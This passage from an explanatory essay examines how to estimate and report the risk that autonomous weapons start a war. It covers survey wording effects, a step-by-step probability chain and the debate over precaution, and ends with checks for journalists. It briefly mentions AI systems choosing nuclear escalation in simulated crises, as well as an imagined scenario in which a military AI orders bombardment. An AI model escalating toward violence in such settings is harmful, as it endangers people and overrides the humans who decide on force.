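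The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million.

AI researchers also seem to make the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman found among the forecasters in Istanbul. The Conversation cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate for an extinction-level outcome is about 5 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was 5 per cent among those who considered any way in which AI might cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but 10 per cent among those who considered only a failure to control AI. The second possibility is included in the first, so it can't be more likely.

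Larger surveys don't solve this, because a survey of a thousand researchers who have read the same books may only measure their shared bias more precisely. League and Dawson warn of a similar problem with repeated runs of one language model.

### How the panels have scored

Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, on questions that mostly closed within a year. Their record on AI is worse. In 2022, they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI system did so in July 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions that had closed by then, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. So we can't settle the disagreement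 about those risks by trusting whoever has been right so far.

We can't learn much about which forecaster is more accurate by waiting to see whether a war happens. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain kind of war at 1 per cent a year and another at 5 per cent, and ten peaceful years follow. The first forecast implies a 90 per cent chance of such a decade and the second a 60 per cent chance, so the decade favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. It would take about 73 peaceful years to favour the first by 20 to 1.

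Converting a guessed yearly risk into a ten-year risk can make it sound alarming. If the risk of war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it is about 40 per cent. The calculation is correct if the yearly risk stays constant and the years are independent, but it adds no evidence for the original guess. If the true yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the ten-year risk is about 1 per cent.

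The nuclear experts' 4.5 per cent by 2045 works out at roughly 0.2 per cent a year, from every cause. A war between major powers may well be more likely than that, since it could kill far fewer than 10 million people. But anyone who estimates 1 to 5 per cent a year for autonomous weapons alone should explain why their figure is so much higher.

### Taking a claim apart

A good way to test a dramatic claim is to write it as a chain of events, each of which has to happen for the next to matter. For each step, we can name the best evidence and its type, such as an accident record, an experiment or an expert's opinion. We should also ask whether we would see the same evidence if the step rarely happened. If we would, the evidence doesn't support the step.

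It also helps to separate what could happen from how likely it is. The Nation describes an imagined clash between the United States and China in which JADC2, the Pentagon's project for connecting its sensors and weapons, orders the bombardment of bases in China and then retaliates with tactical nuclear weapons. On 80,000 Hours, a careers website with a podcast, Paul Scharre described a possible tipping point at which fighting becomes too fast for people to stay involved. Both describe possible futures. Scharre was careful to call his a possibility, but a reader can easily remember the scenario and forget that qualification.

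The claim that an autonomous weapon will start a war between major powers by accident can never turn out false, because it has no date. We could check the claim that by the end of 2036, an autonomous weapon belonging to the United States, China or Russia will attack one of the other two without anyone intending it, leading to fighting that kills at least 1,000 people and wouldn't have happened otherwise.

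The percentages below are illustrative guesses rather than measurements, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Best evidence and its kind | What we'd expect if the step were rare | Chance by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the three deploy such weapons within range of each other | Russian drones in Ukraine; American policy (use in war, official documents) | Peacetime patrols keep a human in the loop | 50–90% |
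| A weapon attacks the other side without anyone intending it | Patriot shootdowns in 2003 (accident records) | Logs of long patrols contain few false targets | 20–80% |
| The attack, or the exchange that follows, kills people | Feedback model; Flash Crash (theory, analogy) | In joint tests, exchanges die out after a few shots | 30–70% |
| The other government responds with force | Iran in 1988; Gulf of Tonkin in 1964; wargames (history, experiments) | Governments protest and accept compensation | 5–40% |
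| The fighting grows into a war | Past clashes between nuclear powers (history) | Leaders stop such clashes early | 2–20% |

Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.003 per cent, and multiplying all the high ones gives 4 per cent, more than a thousand times as much. Only someone who was optimistic or pessimistic about every step would reach either extreme. If we pick a value at random from each step's range (evenly on a logarithmic scale), about nine out of ten results fall between 0.02 and 0.6 per cent. A fair report would give that range, mention that the result could be as high as 4 per cent, and make clear that these figures depend on guesses.

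Most of the uncertainty comes from the last two steps, where the high figures are eight and ten times the low ones. Both steps concern what governments do, so learning more about how leaders respond to accidents would narrow the range more than counting drones more accurately. There is little historical evidence about this. The Soviet Union and China stopped their border clashes in 1969 before they became a large war, but the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 probably killed about a thousand soldiers or more.

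Arguments about nuclear decisions also bear on these steps. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and cites an American law from the 2025 defence budget that calls for keeping a human in the loop. This is a good reason to doubt The Nation's scenario, but a weaker reason to doubt the claim in the table, since a war that kills 1,000 people can stay conventional. Slovic and Lin's warning about leaders overwhelmed with information counts against these doubts. Both arguments are plausible, but we can't get a rate from either.

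The steps depend on one another. Navies are most likely to switch their boats to automatic fire when they already expect an attack, which is also when a cabinet is most likely to treat an accident as deliberate. The percentages for the last two steps should therefore assume a tense month, and estimates based on a normal month would be too low. The chain also leaves out wars that begin when a general believes bad advice from a decision-support system, so its total doesn't cover all the risk from military AI.

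### Acting before there is data

Governments still have to decide whether to act on a range of estimates, even a well-reported one. The Conversation argues that a 5 per cent chance of extinction is small but not negligible, and that enforceable limits and independent testing should come now. The case for acting early is strongest when the first failure could be the catastrophe itself. Engineers learned from the Patriot shootdowns and fixed some of the problems, but nobody could count on doing that after a nuclear war. Waiting also makes a weapon harder to restrict, because armed forces that have built their plans around it are reluctant to give it up.

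Critics answer that if a scenario doesn't need evidence, it can justify any policy. A campaigner might argue for a ban on automatic fire by claiming a 0.1 per cent chance that it will start a disastrous war. A general can reply that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the country will lose a war because of the ban. Robert Work's worry about rivals with faster weapons has roughly the same form as the general's reply. If neither the campaigner nor the general has to support the number, the precautionary argument justifies both the ban and the weapons.

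They also worry that predictions of catastrophe distract from present harm. Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* (2026) contrasts the debate about an apocalypse with a "low-intensity" extinction that has already begun. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises two publications that treat the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within ten years as almost certain. For weapons, the worry would be that officials argue about hypothetical wars while people in Kherson are being hunted with drones.

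There is some evidence that concern about existential risks from AI doesn't reduce concern about its present harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made people more concerned about them, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't cover legislators, though, whose limited time could still force them to choose between the two.

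Both sides are partly right, and which has the better case depends largely on the policy's cost. Suppose a war would cost $10 trillion and a safeguard would halve the risk. Across the range of 0.02 to 0.6 per cent, the safeguard would be worth between $1 billion and $30 billion over ten years, even before counting deaths. A cap on automatic fire in peacetime that costs $500 million is worth having anywhere in that range. A $10 billion programme is worth it only if the risk is above 0.2 per cent, so its supporters need better evidence. The cost should include any loss of military protection, which would worry the general in the example.

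Governments can also fund new evidence. For example, two navies could test their software against each other in a simulator run by a third country. They would learn whether exchanges die out, and neither would have to show the other its settings. They could do this before deploying the software, when the results could still change their decision, just as Bethe did his calculation before the atomic test.

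### Checks for writers

- Ask someone who would know whether the event happened, and wait for the answer. If you must publish first, put the doubt in the headline.
- State whether you are describing combat, a test, a simulation or a thought experiment. A UN passage about what the Kargu-2 was able to do became a story about what it had done.
- Count original sources, since ten articles based on one blog post are one source.
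- Replace "AI" with the task the software performed. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* distinguishes tasks as different as tracking objects and estimating collateral damage. Davis (2026) points out that people who hype AI benefit from vague words such as "autonomy".
- Explain what a percentage counts. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses 95 per cent both for launching nuclear strikes and for nuclear signalling in Payne's games.
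- Give an expert's probability together with the exact event, the deadline and the range of other experts' answers.
- Don't treat an absence of past escalation as proof of safety, because a short record is compatible with a substantial risk.
- Leave *The Terminator* out unless the film itself is the subject.
- Correct mistakes where the original readers will see them. Willison (2023) added a note marked "UPDATE" directly below the passage about Hamilton's drone that he had quoted on his blog.
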